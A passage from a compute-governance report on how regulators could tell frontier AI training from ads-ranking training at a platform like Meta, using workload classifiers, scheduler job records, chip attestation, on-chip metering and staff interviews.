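A classifier could flag ranking work as frontier training, or it could accept frontier training that a platform has declared as ranking. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, because a platform runs far more ranking jobs than frontier training jobs. Suppose it ran 995 ranking jobs and five frontier jobs in a quarter, and a classifier had the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured for their easier task. It would probably flag all five frontier jobs along with about 30 ranking jobs (995 × 3.06%), so about six out of seven alarms would be false.

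Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means wrongly reporting a company to a regulator. They suggest first filtering jobs by size. If only 20 of the ranking jobs were large enough to check, the expected number of false alarms would fall below one. But those 20 would include GEM, the ranking model most likely to resemble a language model. Monitoring it for longer might not help, because the resemblance would last for the whole job.

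Each false alarm would take up Meta's time and might require it to show an investigator an unreleased ads model. Missing a frontier run is usually worse, because the regulator might not learn that the developer had safety duties to meet. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator could set the classifier to catch nearly every run and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would prefer not to bother legitimate customers. A developer may also try to disguise its work, and in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test the detection rate fell to 43%.

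Some of the hardest cases may involve no dishonesty. If Meta kept training a Muse model on people's behaviour so that it could recommend Reels, the company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that was recommendation training. With the same architecture and settings, the chips would do almost the same arithmetic whether the tokens stood for words or videos, so power, memory and network measurements would be of little use for telling the two apart. An inspector would have to know what data the model was learning from, or test what it could do.

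### Checking job records

Meta should be able to list each training job's size, start time and duration from its scheduler's records. An auditor could ask Meta to label the large jobs, inspect the code and data for a random sample, and compare the total chip-hours with the number of chips Meta owns.

Heim and colleagues propose a similar process for cloud companies. Customers would declare what their large jobs are for, an automated classifier would check the declarations, and people would investigate the doubtful cases. The classifier would only have to pick out jobs for people to review, so its mistakes would matter less.

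Company-wide compute totals would be a weak check. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, needs about 70 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, enough to provide about 3.7 billion H100-hours in 90 days. The run would use less than 2% of that total, which could fit within an ordinary allowance for repairs and idle time. Auditors would do better to check each cluster separately, because the same run would occupy one of Meta's 24,576-GPU clusters for about four months.

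Job records would show how many chips Meta gives to each ranking project and how often it trains new versions. A competitor could use this to guess which ads products Meta was prioritising. Auditors would also need to see the ranking code for the sampled jobs and the kinds of user data it reads. Meta could limit the exposure by keeping the records on its own premises and publishing only annual totals.

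Ansari rates billing records and similar data as ready to use, but notes that the existing collection doesn't cover companies' own data centres. Lawmakers would therefore have to require platforms such as Meta to keep and share these records.

### Proof from the chips

Chips could also provide evidence about what they ran. Many recent processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can support cryptographic proof of this kind, called attestation. In a simple version:

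1. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
2. The inspector compares the fingerprint with those of programs that a trusted reviewer has already examined.
3. If they match, the inspector knows which program ran without seeing the data it processed.

A program for training transformers could process either text or records of clicks, so a proof of which kind of training took place would have to cover the data as well as the program. Heim and colleagues found that developers had not yet fully validated techniques for such proofs in production, and that researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than on auditing finished models. One method they cite for verifying training data requires the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

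At best, Meta would disclose little more than a signed statement that a job used an approved ranking program and only ad-click records. But a reviewer would first have to examine the ranking code and the format of the data, both of which are commercially valuable. Any change to the code would produce a new fingerprint, so a team running hundreds of experiments would need a quick way to get routine changes approved.

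Another option is an on-chip meter that counts operations. It would disclose much less about ads, but the count alone couldn't distinguish an ads model from a chatbot. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

### Asking the people who did the work

Engineers and managers often know what a training run is for, which a power meter can't measure. Kimpson and colleagues mention staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as possible ways to detect hidden training, but object that both require trusting the operator's employees. An inspector can reduce that problem by interviewing people from different teams and comparing their answers with the job records. Some employees will know only their own part of the work. Someone who replaces faulty GPUs, for example, may not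 know what the cluster is training.

Interviews could reveal a lot about Meta's ads business. An engineer who explains why a cluster moved from GEM to Muse may have to say which ads project lost its chips. Meta could agree on the topics in advance and release staff from confidentiality agreements for those topics only. It would have less control over what a whistleblower disclosed, though a confidential channel to the regulator would at least keep commercial details from competitors.

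Interviews may be most useful when measurements and job labels are ambiguous. With a Muse model retrained to recommend Reels, for example, an inspector could ask the engineers whether they had tried to preserve its ability to write and reason, and then test for that ability.
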